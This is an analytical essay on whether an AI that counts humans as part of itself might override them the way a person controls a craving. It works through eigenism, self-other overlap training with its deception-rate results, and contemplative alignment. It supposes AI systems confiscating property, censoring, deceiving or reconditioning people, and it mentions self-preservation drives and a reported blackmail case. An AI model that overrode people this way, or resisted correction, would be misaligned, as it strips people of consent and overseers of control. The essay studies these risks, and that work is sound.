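# Self-control as a model for how an AI might override humans it counts as part of itself

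## The argument from self-control

The argument from self-control is an objection to proposals to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by having it count humans as part of itself. The aim of these proposals is that the AI, in looking after itself, would also look after humans. But people suppress some of their own desires, discipline others and try to train the worst ones away, and an AI that regarded humans as part of itself might do the same to them.

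A smoker who wants to stop is the simplest case. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a man who grinds his cigarettes down the kitchen disposal in self-disgust and three hours later is looking for a shop that will sell him more. *Have You Built a Quit Plan?*, a US government guide for people giving up smoking, likewise recommends throwing out every cigarette and match, getting rid of lighters and ashtrays, and keeping no spare pack "just in case". A smoker who follows this advice will badly want a cigarette by evening and find none in the house, but hardly anyone would say that he has wronged somebody by arranging this.

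Suppose an AI runs the man's household and counts him as part of itself. It knows about his resolutions and relapses. One morning it has his cigarettes thrown out, takes tobacco off the shopping order and stops his card from working at the corner shop. He never asked for this, and he protests. (If he had asked, the case would raise no puzzle, because the AI would be like the trustworthy friend whom, as Schelling notes, some people ask to police their cigarettes.) The AI treats his protest the way he treats a craving at ten at night, as intense but temporary. It bears him no ill will, and if his lungs fail, it loses something it counts as part of itself.

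An agent's self-boundary is the line it draws between what it treats as itself and what it treats as other. An included human is a person inside an AI's self-boundary. That person need not have agreed to be included, or even know about it. Schelling mentions the writer Lewis Thomas's idea that one-celled creatures do much of the body's work without knowing that they belong to us, and might resent it if they found out. To override a person, or a part of a mind, is to act against what that person or part wants. One can do this by blocking the want (keeping no cigarettes in the house), putting pressure on it (allowing no television on days when one smokes) or reshaping it (getting a treatment that makes the craving fade).

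### Why anyone would widen an AI's self-boundary

An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, so a drive toward self-preservation may arise even in systems whose designers never wanted one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the same reasoning favours gaining control over one's surroundings, including humans. In *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, Davey Morse (2025) thinks developers should give up hope of building systems without this drive, leave it in place and work on what it protects.

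Morse imagines a superintelligence that is ten times as powerful as humans at reasoning, managing or persuading and can get its own resources. Morse assumes that competition among AI systems will eventually shape it more than its makers do. If the system draws its self-boundary around its own hardware, software and directives, it treats everything else as a means to an end. Humans are then possible helpers, bystanders or threats, and in the extreme case the system takes the biosphere apart for materials. Morse cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms it can use for something else". If the boundary instead includes living things in general, the same drive to survive leads the system to protect them, because harming them "would feel like self-harm".

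Morse offers two reasons why a system might count other living things as part of itself, and presents them as intuition pumps, not proofs. First, other life is a form of insurance, because over very long periods a varied living world can absorb shocks that might destroy a lone AI, much as smaller and more varied animals carried life on after the dinosaurs. Second, because its hardware and code will change, the system may conclude that its lasting core is a striving to survive, and it will find the same striving in people. Morse thinks developers could encourage this wider view by training early systems on stories and goals that treat other living creatures as part of their group, and by getting them to plan over centuries.

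Readers of the essay doubted that any of this would happen. One objected that selection among individual AIs works much faster than selection among groups, so humanity would be gone before the wider self-boundary became an advantage. Morse replied that a superintelligence could foresee the advantage without waiting for selection to reveal it. Another reader saw no reason why a superintelligence would need to define itself, and also asked why an AI that thinks a million years ahead might not decide that the charitable thing was to put people out of their misery. This last worry is close to the argument from self-control, because the reader was supposing for the moment that the AI cares about people and asking what it would do to them out of care.

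Other proposals aim at a similar result by different means. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that an AI with a deep private history with a person would protect that person as it protects itself, and uses a parent with an infant as the model. That model is relevant here because parents often override their infants out of love. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes fine-tuning that makes a language model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. Other researchers draw on contemplative traditions that treat the division between self and other as an illusion.

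### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. An AI with a widened self-boundary would class the wants of included humans as desires within itself.
2. Agents routinely suppress, discipline and retrain their own desires, and are often right to do so.
3. What permits them to do this is that the desires are their own, so that they do not need the consent of any part.
4. The AI would carry the practice over to included humans.

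The conclusion is that the AI would override included humans without hostility, and while caring for the whole to which they belong.

This is a prediction about conduct, so a system could act on premise 3 even if it were false. People constantly write as though what they do to themselves is nobody else's business, and an AI that learned from their writing might apply the same idea. Refuting premise 3 would therefore show that the AI wrongs the smoker, but not that it would leave him alone.

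When the smoker destroys his own cigarettes, he benefits and the craving goes unsatisfied. In the household example, the AI appears to act for the man's sake, which makes the example milder than the argument behind it. By premise 1, the man takes the place of the craving, and the beneficiary is the larger self, which might contain the AI and millions of other people. The AI might find that this larger self does better if one human within it gives up a career or leaves a city he loves. People regularly sacrifice a single desire in this way for the sake of the rest of their lives.

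### Outcomes that resemble this one

Yudkowsky's remark describes an indifferent AI, which would care about neither the man nor his cigarettes unless they got in its way. Morse proposes the wider self-boundary as a remedy for this indifference, and someone who makes the argument from self-control can agree that the remedy works.

An AI might instead sacrifice people for interests separate from theirs, treating them as rivals or instruments even if it understands very well what they want. Blackmail is an example. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #73* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic said it had eliminated blackmail by its model Claude, behaviour that came from internet text about self-preserving or villainous AIs. A blackmailer gains from what the victim gives up, whereas an AI that overrides a human it counts as part of itself treats his loss as its own and judges it worth bearing,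 as a dieter does with hunger.

Ordinary paternalism toward someone seen as other is harder to distinguish from this kind of override, because the cigarettes are thrown away in both cases. Schelling explains self-management by comparing it to managing another person in a close relation, such as a child or a pupil. A child who scratches its chicken pox while asleep needs mittens, and so does an adult. He wanted to apply what people already know about handling others to the self. The argument from self-control takes his comparison in the opposite direction and loses the duty to justify the intervention to the person affected. A parent or a doctor who takes away someone's cigarettes knows that the smoker is another person. The smoker can ask what gives them the right, and they owe him a reply, such as that he is too young to judge or that he will be grateful next year, though not every reply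 is a good one. Under premise 3 the AI owes him no reply, just as he owes none to his craving when he restricts his own choices for his own good, which philosophers call self-paternalism.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that if aliens do not want to be killed, that is in itself a reason against killing them. Other reasons may outweigh it, and a decent paternalist will sometimes conclude that they do, but only after weighing the person's unwillingness. The smoker at ten at night gives his craving no such weight. He wants to know how strong it is and how to get past it.

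### What would support or undermine each premise

Premise 1 concerns how an AI would class the wants of a person it includes in itself, which is not settled by its taking the person's wellbeing into its own. Morse writes of kin and of a guardian, and kin have wishes of their own that one can consult. An AI might also treat an included human as a second source of its own decisions, so that his decision to smoke would in some sense be the AI's. The premise would gain support if, after a change in its self-boundary, a system began to handle a person's requests the way it handles its own conflicting inclinations. Measuring the overlap between a model's representations of self and other could help show whether the boundary had moved, though two representations can be alike without the model treating either as an impulse. More fundamentally, *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model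 themselves, warns that human concepts such as self and intent often fit AIs poorly in their usual form. If so, "a desire within itself" might not refer to anything definite in such a system.

Premise 2 combines an observation with a judgement. Psychologists can check the observation: how often people resist their desires, what methods they use, and how well those methods work. Schelling gives a rough indication of how much people would like to change their desires. He supposed that 30 million Americans would use a painless and reliable way to quit smoking that also ended the wish to smoke, and that it would be worth at least about $100 billion to them, counting only the money saved on cigarettes. His example of the smoker who goes out to a late shop suggests how often cruder methods fail. The methods matter as much as the success rate. If successful self-control turned out to consist mostly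 of avoiding temptation or bargaining with oneself, an AI that copied it would be copying something gentler than suppression. The judgement that people are "often right" is harder to test, because it requires a view about which desire should have prevailed. Schelling thinks that a heart patient who binges at midnight seems to need more self-control. He is much less sure which side to take when people who starve themselves to be as thin as film stars abandon the effort and eat a good meal in good company.

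The evidence for premise 3 is mostly cases and the judgments people can defend about them. When a desire is one's own, other things are usually true too: the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit, the craving cannot follow an argument, and the decision is often reversible. Learning which of these facts makes it permissible to override the desire requires cases where some hold and others don't. Schelling describes one from his boyhood. A film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition inspired him to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision every evening, and a cold boy woke in the night, cursed him and swore to restore the blanket. By the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and he felt none of the cold he was imposing. If this was acceptable simply because both boys were Schelling, the case supports premise 3. But it may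 have been acceptable because the cold boy would share in any toughness that resulted, or because so little was at stake, and one would then have to ask whether the same is true of an AI and a smoker. Cases in which people seem to do wrong by treating themselves badly would be more direct evidence against the premise.

Premise 4 needs evidence from AI systems. *The Artificial Self* claims that self-models cause behaviour and reports some experiments. To test premise 4, researchers could change what a system counts as itself, then record whether it becomes more willing to go against the stated wishes of the people it now counts as part of itself. If the system still asked for their permission, that would count against the premise. It might well do so, since human writing discusses consent as much as willpower.

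Self-control could also change when an AI applied it to humans it counts as part of itself. Schelling observes that deceit, though common between people, is nearly useless against oneself, because it is hard to hide something and then forget where it is. A doctor could lie to a patient that the next cigarette will kill him, but the patient could not make himself believe the same lie. An AI could lie to an included human without this difficulty. In Schelling's account, the two selves also alternate in command, and the wayward one is often as ingenious as the other, which is how a man who destroyed his cigarettes in the afternoon ends up buying more that evening. The superintelligence in Morse's essay would be ten times as capable as an included human, who might therefore never get a turn in command.

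## Ways an AI could count a human as part of itself

Premise 1, that an AI would class the wants of included humans as its own, is hard to judge in general because researchers propose different ways to widen the self-boundary. Some would give a person's wellbeing weight in the AI's own interests. Some would train the AI to process information about a person much as it processes information about itself. Others would give the AI a picture of the world without a sharp line between self and other. A system could have any one of these features without the others, and how it would treat a person's wants depends on which it has.

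### Giving a person's wellbeing weight

Hendrycks builds eigenism on one equation. An agent takes every being that has wellbeing, multiplies that being's wellbeing (w) by its connectedness to the agent (c), and adds up the results:

S = Σ c · w

The agent then acts to maximize S. A being's connectedness is the share of the agent's identity pattern that the being carries. Hendrycks pictures the pattern as a mosaic of informational tiles, such as memories, skills and values, and everyone who carries a tile splits the credit for it equally. Suppose an AI's pattern amounts to 100 units of information. If only the AI and a woman called Ana remember a long collaboration worth 10 units, each gets credit for 5, which adds 0.05 to Ana's connectedness. Knowing English may also be worth 10 units, but a billion others know it too, so it adds almost nothing. This equal split is a simplified form of the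 Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result, and it assumes that the tiles are independent. At the extremes of the equation, an egoist gives itself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same connectedness.

Now suppose Ana and a man called Ben each have a connectedness of 0.2 to the AI. This is higher than Hendrycks's rough estimates for a typical human, which are 0.093 for a spouse, 0.085 for an only child and less than a trillionth for a foreign stranger. Ana climbs alone and without ropes. Allowing for the falls she is likely to have, the AI puts her wellbeing at 60 if she keeps climbing and 75 if she stops. Stopping her raises S by 0.2 × 15, which is 3. A lower connectedness would shrink the gain but not turn it into a loss.

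Next the AI considers taking 10 points of wellbeing from Ana to give Ben 15. Her loss would lower S by 2 and his gain would raise it by 3, for a net gain of 1. Ana would get nothing in return for her loss, which is what the philosopher John Rawls objected to in utilitarian trade-offs between people. If her connectedness were 0.4, the AI would leave her alone, but only because the trade would then lower S.

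Neither sum includes whether Ana agreed. Her agreement can matter only through w, which Hendrycks leaves open. It could be pleasure, satisfied preferences or the possession of various goods. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, her protests count only as much as the distress behind them. If it consists of satisfied preferences, and she badly wants both to climb and to be left alone, then stopping her might lower her wellbeing from 60 to 50 and S by 2, so the AI would let her climb. Her objection would not prevent the trade with Ben, because it is already included in the 10 points she loses. The AI would also have a reason to change her preference, since stopping her would frustrate one less wish if she no longer cared about climbing. To give her a veto, one would have to define wellbeing so that acting on her without her consent always takes more from her than anybody else could gain, which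 would build into the definition a protection that people usually assign to rights.

In an appendix, Hendrycks offers something like a right, for readers who think that benefits to the worst-off matter more. He replaces w with a curve whose shape depends on how irreplaceable the person is. For someone like Ana, whom nobody could restore from a backup, the curve can be the natural logarithm. As w approaches 0, which stands for death, ln w falls without limit, so no finite gain to Ben could justify destroying her. The curve does not protect her climbing in the same way. Going from 60 to 75 moves the logarithm from 4.09 to 4.32 and raises S by about 0.04, so the AI still has reason to stop her. The trade with Ben now raises S if he starts below 75 and lowers it if he starts above 75. This rule seems fairer, but it still does not require anyone to ask Ana.

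Even the guarantee against destruction is lost when Hendrycks changes the expression to ln(w + 1) to cover suffering, where w is negative. The new expression equals 0 at w = 0, so Ana's death counts as a loss of 0.2 × ln 61, or about 0.82. Under the same formula, the wellbeing of a backed-up software assistant counts linearly because the assistant is replaceable. If it also had a connectedness of 0.2, five extra points of wellbeing for it would be worth 1.0, which outweighs the loss from Ana's death.

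He thinks the variant is probably unnecessary, because an agent that plans ahead will guard its irreplaceable carriers anyway. But this gives the AI a reason to stop Ana from climbing. That reason gets stronger as more of the AI's history survives only in her, because the AI would lose more if she fell.

### Changing the person instead of her circumstances

S is a sum of products, so an agent can raise it by increasing either factor, wellbeing or connectedness. Hendrycks calls these the two levers of social policy and thinks raising connectedness is often the better use of resources. He has in mind a planner who draws a lonely person or a recovering addict back into networks of trust and mutual obligation. An AI that applied the same idea to its own S might instead try to make Ana carry more of its pattern, for example by teaching her its values or filling her weekends with its projects.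 If her connectedness rose from 0.2 to 0.25 and nothing else changed, S would go up by 3, as much as it would from stopping her climbing. S would rise even if the process made her less happy, as long as her wellbeing stayed above 48.

Because carriers split the credit for each tile, the shares of connectedness add up to 1, and S is a weighted average of wellbeing. Any share Ana gains comes from another carrier. If the extra 0.05 comes from the AI's own share, and the AI's wellbeing is also 60, S does not change. The AI gains from reshaping her only if she is better off than whoever loses the credit, or if a second copy makes the pattern more likely to last. The second possibility is plausible, because Hendrycks argues that an eigenist AI has an incentive to pass on its pattern, and mentions teaching humans as one way to do so.

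He also anticipates the objection that this would produce a society of contented people who are much alike. He replies that splitting the credit penalises sameness. If everyone has the same beliefs and lives by the same scripts, each person's share of the credit shrinks, so the planner should want distinct but connected lives. This is a good argument against producing copies of one satisfactory person, but it protects Ana less. She could lose her climbing and still become a highly distinctive carrier of the AI's pattern, with memories and projects that nobody else has. Her distinctive traits raise her connectedness only where they overlap with that pattern, so if the AI has no part in her love of rock faces, losing that love doesn't lower her connectedness. The theory does discourage erasing the history she shares with the AI.

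Hendrycks adds that agents have much stronger reasons not to harm persons than to help strangers. Other people will condemn cruelty, and persons maintain the institutions that an AI's own continuation may depend on. These reasons would deter an AI from callousness, but whether they would also deter it from well-meant interference depends on whether onlookers object.

### An older formula, and where the wants go

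*AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022) had already proposed a similar "elastic" identity. Its agent has an identity set, which may include people, groups or causes, each at some distance d from the agent. A payoff to something at distance d counts γ^d times as much as a payoff to the agent, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast identification fades with distance. The agent's utility is the weighted average of these payoffs.

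One test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects, but a player who includes the other at distance 1, and treats the other's two moves as equally likely, does better by cooperating once γ exceeds one third.

In this game the other player keeps control of his own move, so identifying with him affects only what the agent itself does. If the agent controlled both moves, things would look different. At γ = 1 it values his payoff exactly as it values its own, and it would make him cooperate even when he could have had 10 by defecting and gets 6 instead. Srinivasa and Deshmukh take their model of identity partly from living bodies, which, they observe, strive to preserve the self that runs through all their cells and not any particular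 cell. (The biologist Michael Levin also stresses how disposable a body's parts can be.)

An AI built on either formula might well override Ana, but not because it treated her wants as its own impulses. Both formulas count her as a separate being with her own wellbeing, and her wish to climb counts, if at all, as evidence of what is good for her. A utilitarian official who thought of her only as a citizen could make the same calculation. Hendrycks remarks that connectedness need not involve identity and that his equation is a general formula for weighted wellbeing.

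Eigenism comes closer to premise 1 in the explanation Hendrycks attaches to the equation, which treats love as enlarged self-concern. A blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects that you should help your wife and child for their sake, not because they are "sort of you", and that eigenism is egoism with a different view of what the ego contains. This criticism seems right about the explanation. An AI that had absorbed the explanation might start to regard Ana's protest as an internal matter, which an AI that merely maximised S would have no need to do.

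### Representing a person as it represents itself

Self-other overlap training makes a model's representations of itself and of others more alike. It targets how the model processes information rather than what it values. *Self-Other Overlap*, a post by AE Studio, the company that developed the method, also says the training should preserve the model's performance.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* describes training a language model to process prompts about itself and prompts about others more similarly. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the goal, and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The researchers ran the model on each prompt and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes before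 producing a word, at one chosen layer. They then adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets of activations, using many items and wordings. They never rewarded the model for an honest answer.

The researchers tested the result with a story in which the model wants to steal an expensive object, knows which of two rooms holds it and which holds a cheap one, and has to recommend a room to Bob, who also wants the expensive object. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. They also checked whether the model could still distinguish itself from Bob, using a second story in which the two have seen the same object in different places and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. The experiments date from 2024, and newer systems have since surpassed the models tested.

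| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers when told to be honest | Deceptive answers after overlap training | Correct about Bob's belief after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

On a general test of ability, Mistral, the smallest model, scored about the same as before, and the other two scored about half a point lower out of ten. The effect carried over unevenly to new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models went from almost always deceiving Bob to never deceiving him, while Mistral still deceived him nearly every time.

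The last column of the table counts against premise 1, at least for systems like these. A model that can identify where Bob thinks the object is has not confused Bob's mind with its own. Bob also benefited from the training, because he got the answer he had asked for. But the burglar story is a special case, since the advice the model would give itself is also the advice Bob wants. The two differ for the smoker at ten at night, who wants directions to a shop that is still open, while a person trying to quit tells himself to stay at home.

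A second experiment in the same paper suggests that overlap can also be closer to disregarding another agent than to including it. The experiment involved two simple simulated agents and two landmarks, one of them the goal. Only one agent knew which landmark was the goal. The other followed it, and the informed agent earned a reward when its follower ended up at the wrong landmark. The researchers trained the informed agent so that its activations with the follower in view resembled its activations with the follower out of view. Its behaviour came to resemble that of an agent with no incentive to deceive. This can be described as treating another like oneself, but the agent had learned to react to the follower's presence much as it reacted to being alone.

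Wants pose a special difficulty for the method. Critics on alignment forums have objected that if a human wants coffee, the AI should get coffee for the human, not for itself. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* proposes future training that would bring together how a model processes its own preferences and how it processes the user's, but acknowledges that some tasks need the two kept distinct. The coffee objection is usually about incompetence, but it also bears on premise 1. An AI that registered Ana's wish for coffee as its own might suppress that wish, as people do when they talk themselves out of a fourth cup.

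People seem able to care about each other's wants without this confusion. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes a distinct human motive, the desire for others to satisfy their preferences in the way they themselves would like. Someone who prefers chocolate wants a friend who prefers vanilla to get vanilla. The essay grants that one may still want to override a friend in some cases. But the motive depends on keeping the two sets of tastes apart, so it is far from obvious that more overlap would produce it.

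One forum commenter doubted that the overlap would last. Suppose a system feels a little anticipatory pleasure when it sees that Joe is about to eat a cookie. Joe eats it, the system receives no reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the anticipation next time. After enough cookies, the anticipation disappears. The developer replied that human empathy survives this pressure, so some mechanism must protect it, and both agreed that somebody should find out what the mechanism is. The commenter added that if the overlap did last, an AI that suffers when it sees people suffer could relieve its own suffering by painlessly killing them or by learning not to look.

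Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call overlap training primarily intuition-driven and point out that it relies on correctly locating a model's representations of self and other. They propose instead a system that discovers other agents by testing which parts of its surroundings it can predict with its own decision-making machinery. In a test on a 15-by-15 grid, the system started from an agent that had learned to collect food. It observed a different agent that had learned to head for one edge, along with a decoy that moved at random. It learned to imitate the purposeful agent despite the decoy, and after 35 episodes its score was approaching that agent's.

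Kuhn and colleagues eventually want a joint policy, which would use some function to combine the AI's policy with those of the agents around it. They have not yet said which function. One might let Ana decide how she spends her own weekends, and another might let the AI win every conflict. Whichever function they choose, Ana's policy still enters it as hers, and the AI has to work out what that policy is by watching her, whereas a person doesn't learn about his own craving for a cigarette by watching himself.

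### A world without a sharp line between self and other

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, list overlap training among several ways to give an AI what they call non-duality, an idea they take mainly from Buddhism. A non-dual AI would model itself and its environment as one interdependent process and see no fundamental line between its own welfare and that of humans or ecosystems. They favour a mathematical framework that treats a mind as a system that constantly predicts its own sensory input. In that framework, making an AI non-dual means lowering its confidence in the assumption that it is inherently separate. They expect such an AI to equate the suffering of others with its own and therefore to avoid causing it.

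Laukkonen and colleagues explicitly reject the reading of non-duality as the merger that premise 1 describes, though the two sound very similar. They describe non-duality as an awareness that the distinctions between one's own body and actions and those of the world and other agents are constructed and interdependent. People with this awareness can still make those distinctions and function normally. The paper contrasts this with intense meditative states in which people briefly lose track of where their bodies end. An AI that met this description would know that the wish to smoke was the man's and that the decision to cancel his cigarettes was its own.

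Non-duality is one of four principles in their proposal, and some of the others are harder to reconcile with leaving people alone. Mindfulness would have the AI watch its inner processes and correct harmful subgoals early, as a meditator notices an unwholesome thought and gently turns away from it. If the AI counted Ana's wish to climb among its inner processes, it would already have a procedure for correcting that wish. For boundless care, they suggest that an AI should treat the suffering of others as its own error signal, but also recognise when suffering is necessary for a longer-term goal, as in raising a child. An AI that saw adults the way a parent sees a child would see many things in them to correct.

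The remaining principle, emptiness, works in the opposite direction. It would have the AI hold every goal and belief as provisional, presumably including the belief that Ana would be better off on the ground. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that a non-dual system has no separate main agent set over sub-agents. Self-control as people ordinarily describe it needs somebody in charge. If the training weakened the AI's sense of being in charge as much as its sense of its own boundaries, the AI would be less inclined to discipline anybody.

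Their evidence so far comes from prompting. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and compared its ordinary responses with its responses under instructions based on each principle and on all of them combined. Another language model scored the answers for safety. Most of the instructions produced a statistically significant improvement, and the combined version did particularly well on prompts about self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech. An instruction to reflect on non-duality may not change how a model represents itself, so the pilot provides little evidence about what a wider self-boundary would do. Safety scores also don't measure respect for what people want. The safe response to a request for help with self-harm is to refuse, so a model inclined to override people for their own good might score very well.

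### What premise 1 needs

The man may simply manage his craving only if it is his own and he can also step back from it and decide whether to act on it. Premise 1 requires an AI to be in the same position toward Ana. It must register her wish to climb as its own, yet still be able to step back from that wish, judge it and turn it down.

An AI that weighs a climber's wellbeing has a standpoint from which to judge her wish to climb, but the wish is still hers and not the AI's. If the AI's representations of itself and of her overlapped, the wish might become its own, but an AI that only shared her enthusiasm would be more likely to go climbing with her than to stop her. Non-duality, as Laukkonen and colleagues define it, keeps the two agents distinct. The AI most likely to override her as a form of self-control is therefore one that already ranks its own inclinations and vetoes some of them,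 and whose overlap training has been extended to preferences, as researchers at AE Studio have proposed.

An AI that merely gives weight to Ana's wellbeing might still lock away her climbing shoes. But she could then object that it has misjudged what makes her life go well, or that Ben's gain does not make up for her loss, and either objection would bear on the AI's reasons for acting.

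## What people do to their own desires, and how well it works

An AI that came to treat a person's wants as its own would still need a way to handle the ones it judged harmful, and it could copy the many ways people handle their own. According to Premise 2, people suppress, discipline and retrain such desires. Psychologists have measured how often people do these things and what happens when they do, and the results support part of that description.

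### Self-control and its neighbours

Self-control is bringing one's conduct or desires into line with what one judges best, despite a competing desire. *The skill of self-control*, a philosophical paper, traces the need for it to a conflict between a temptation and a commitment, such as an intention or a judgement about what is best. A heavy smoker who has never thought he should stop has no such conflict.

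When a man who has resolved to quit smoking lights a cigarette, an onlooker can't tell from the act alone whether he has shown weakness of will, acted under compulsion, or changed his mind. If he still thinks he shouldn't smoke, he shows weakness of will. If the craving would have moved him whatever he thought and however hard he tried to resist, he acts under compulsion. But perhaps he is 85, has reconsidered, and now thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. Then he hasn't failed at anything, because he no longer holds the commitment.

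The man can misread his own case, since people who crave something are good at finding reasons to have it. But he can at least ask himself what he now thinks best, and his answer partly settles the matter, whereas an AI has to infer what he thinks. If the AI expects people to argue for their cravings, it will tend to mistake a change of mind for a relapse.

Ana, the climber, fits the definition less well than the smoker does because she has no commitment against climbing. The AI, not Ana, thinks she would do better to stop, so stopping her counts as self-control only if the AI's judgement and her desire belong to a single agent. The argument relies on Premise 1 for that claim.

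Psychologists long defined self-control as the effortful inhibition of impulses. *The 'Operational' Definition of Self-Control* argues that this is too narrow, because people who want a healthy body or a degree must also start doing things they don't feel like doing. Reports from daily life support this. Participants in *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* sent in 41,461 reports and described a self-control conflict in about a third of them. About half of the conflicts were about starting something, most often studying, and only about a fifth were about resisting a temptation. An AI that copied this pattern would spend more time pushing Ana to do her tax return than stopping her from climbing rock faces.

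### The methods, and the same acts done to someone else

*Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016) arranges methods of self-control by how early a person intervenes. In its process model, an impulse develops as a person enters a situation, attends to some part of it, interprets what he notices and then feels an urge to act. He can intervene at any of these stages, and the model predicts that intervening early works best because it can prevent the conflict from arising.

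The earliest method is to choose one's situations. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* gives the example of people at a pub who see other customers smoking and begin to want a cigarette. Someone trying to quit can spend the evening elsewhere. If an AI decided which places Ana could visit, it would be confining her.

People can also change the situation they are in. A dieter asks the waiter not to bring the dessert cart round, and a student goes to the library without a phone. Some of these changes are commitment devices, which remove or penalise a later choice. If an AI tried this with Ana by taking away her climbing shoes, it would be confiscating her property.

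People also control their desires by turning their attention away from what they want. The psychologist Walter Mischel put a treat in front of four- and five-year-olds and told them they could eat it now or have two if they waited, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. The successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games with their hands and feet, and one managed to fall asleep. *The skill of self-control* reports that children told to think "fun thoughts" waited twice as long as those told to think about the reward. The nearest equivalent between people is censorship. For example, the AI might filter mountains out of everything Ana reads and watches.

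In reappraisal, a person keeps paying attention to the temptation but thinks about it differently. The smoker looks at the packet and thinks about his lungs. An AI could try this on Ana by telling her about climbing accidents. That would be ordinary persuasion as long as she could check the stories and argue back. If the AI controlled everything she heard on the subject, it would be indoctrinating her.

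The last stage is to suppress the response itself. The smoker feels the full craving but keeps his hands in his pockets. To get the same result with another person, one has to coerce her by holding her back or threatening her.

People also retrain themselves to feel the urge less often. The smoker can make tea after dinner every night until he reaches for tea instead of a cigarette. He can also use extinction, in which a cue gradually loses its effect because the reward no longer follows it. For example, he can drink his morning coffee without a cigarette until coffee no longer makes him want one. Extinction seldom erases the earlier learning, so the craving may return after a gap or in an unfamiliar place. If an AI used either method on Ana without her agreement, it would be conditioning her.

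These harsh names don't fit every case in which one party manages another's impulses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Self-Control Strategies Involve Much More Than Willpower, Research Shows* reports that some strategies work better when somebody else applies them, such as an electricity company showing customers how much their neighbours use. A customer can throw the comparison away or complain about it. Ana couldn't do either if the AI had arranged her surroundings, without telling her, so that climbing never came up.

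### How often people resist

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, had 205 adults carry beepers for a week and asked them, whenever the beeper went off, whether they were feeling a desire or had just felt one. The participants reported 7,827 desires. More than a quarter were desires to eat, and another tenth were desires to sleep. Just over half didn't conflict with any other goal. People actively resisted 42% of their desires, and they acted on 17% of the desires they resisted, compared with 70% of those they didn't.

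The descriptive half of premise 2 therefore looks sound. People resist their own desires many times a week and usually succeed at the time. Willpower may not explain the whole drop from 70% to 17%, because the study recorded what people did without assigning anyone to resist, and people may resist more when they expect to succeed. The researchers also estimated that people who resisted gave in to 26% of the strongest desires, compared with 11% of the weakest.

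Most of this evidence, however, concerns small and short-lived desires. The median desire lasted 16 to 20 minutes, so someone who resists a biscuit will often have stopped wanting it within half an hour. Ana's desire to climb might last for decades and shape her choice of job, home and friends. People's success in resisting small desires is weak evidence that anyone could suppress one like hers, or that suppressing it would leave the rest of her life intact.

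People with high self-control tended to resist their desires less often than others did. Hofmann and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire that measures self-control as a lasting trait. Participants who scored well above average reported weaker desires and less conflict, and even at the same level of conflict they resisted less often (35% of the time, against 42% for those well below average). Perfectionists reported more conflict and more resistance. In *Beyond Resistance*, a study of 559 people across 32,049 occasions, Wenzel (2026) similarly found that people high in self-control had fewer conflicts and indulged selectively instead of abstaining across the board. An AI that held the humans it counts as part of itself to exacting standards would presumably resemble the perfectionists and find much in those humans to resist.

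### Whether resistance gets people what they want

Resisting a piece of cake may keep someone from eating it without helping their diet much. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), Milyavskaya and Inzlicht asked 159 first-year students at McGill University to each name four goals for the semester, such as learning French. For one week, they texted the students five times a day to ask what they desired, how much it conflicted with each goal and how hard they were trying to resist. At the end of the semester, 107 students reported on their progress.

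Students who resisted harder made no more progress than the others. A statistical model that left resistance out fitted the data about 24 times better than one that included it. But students who generally felt more temptation made less progress on all their goals (standardised effect −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.02).

Milyavskaya and Inzlicht conclude that people should remove temptations from their surroundings instead of trying to build up willpower. That may be good advice, but it goes beyond their data, because they didn't change anyone's surroundings and the interval around their estimate comes very close to zero. A student who felt fewer temptations against one goal was also no more likely to reach it than her other goals. Some other difference between the more and less tempted students could explain the result, though the result held when the researchers controlled for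 neuroticism and trait self-control.

A popular explanation for the limits of willpower is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use. If this were true, it would give desires some protection, because people would have to choose which ones to fight. More than 200 laboratory studies seemed to show that people who exert self-control on one task do worse on the next. In 2016, a multi-laboratory replication led by Martin Hagger failed to find the effect. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, Roy Baumeister, the theory's best-known proponent, and Kathleen Vohs objected that the organisers would accept only computerised tasks that did not depend on language or culture, which ruled out every procedure Baumeister had suggested.

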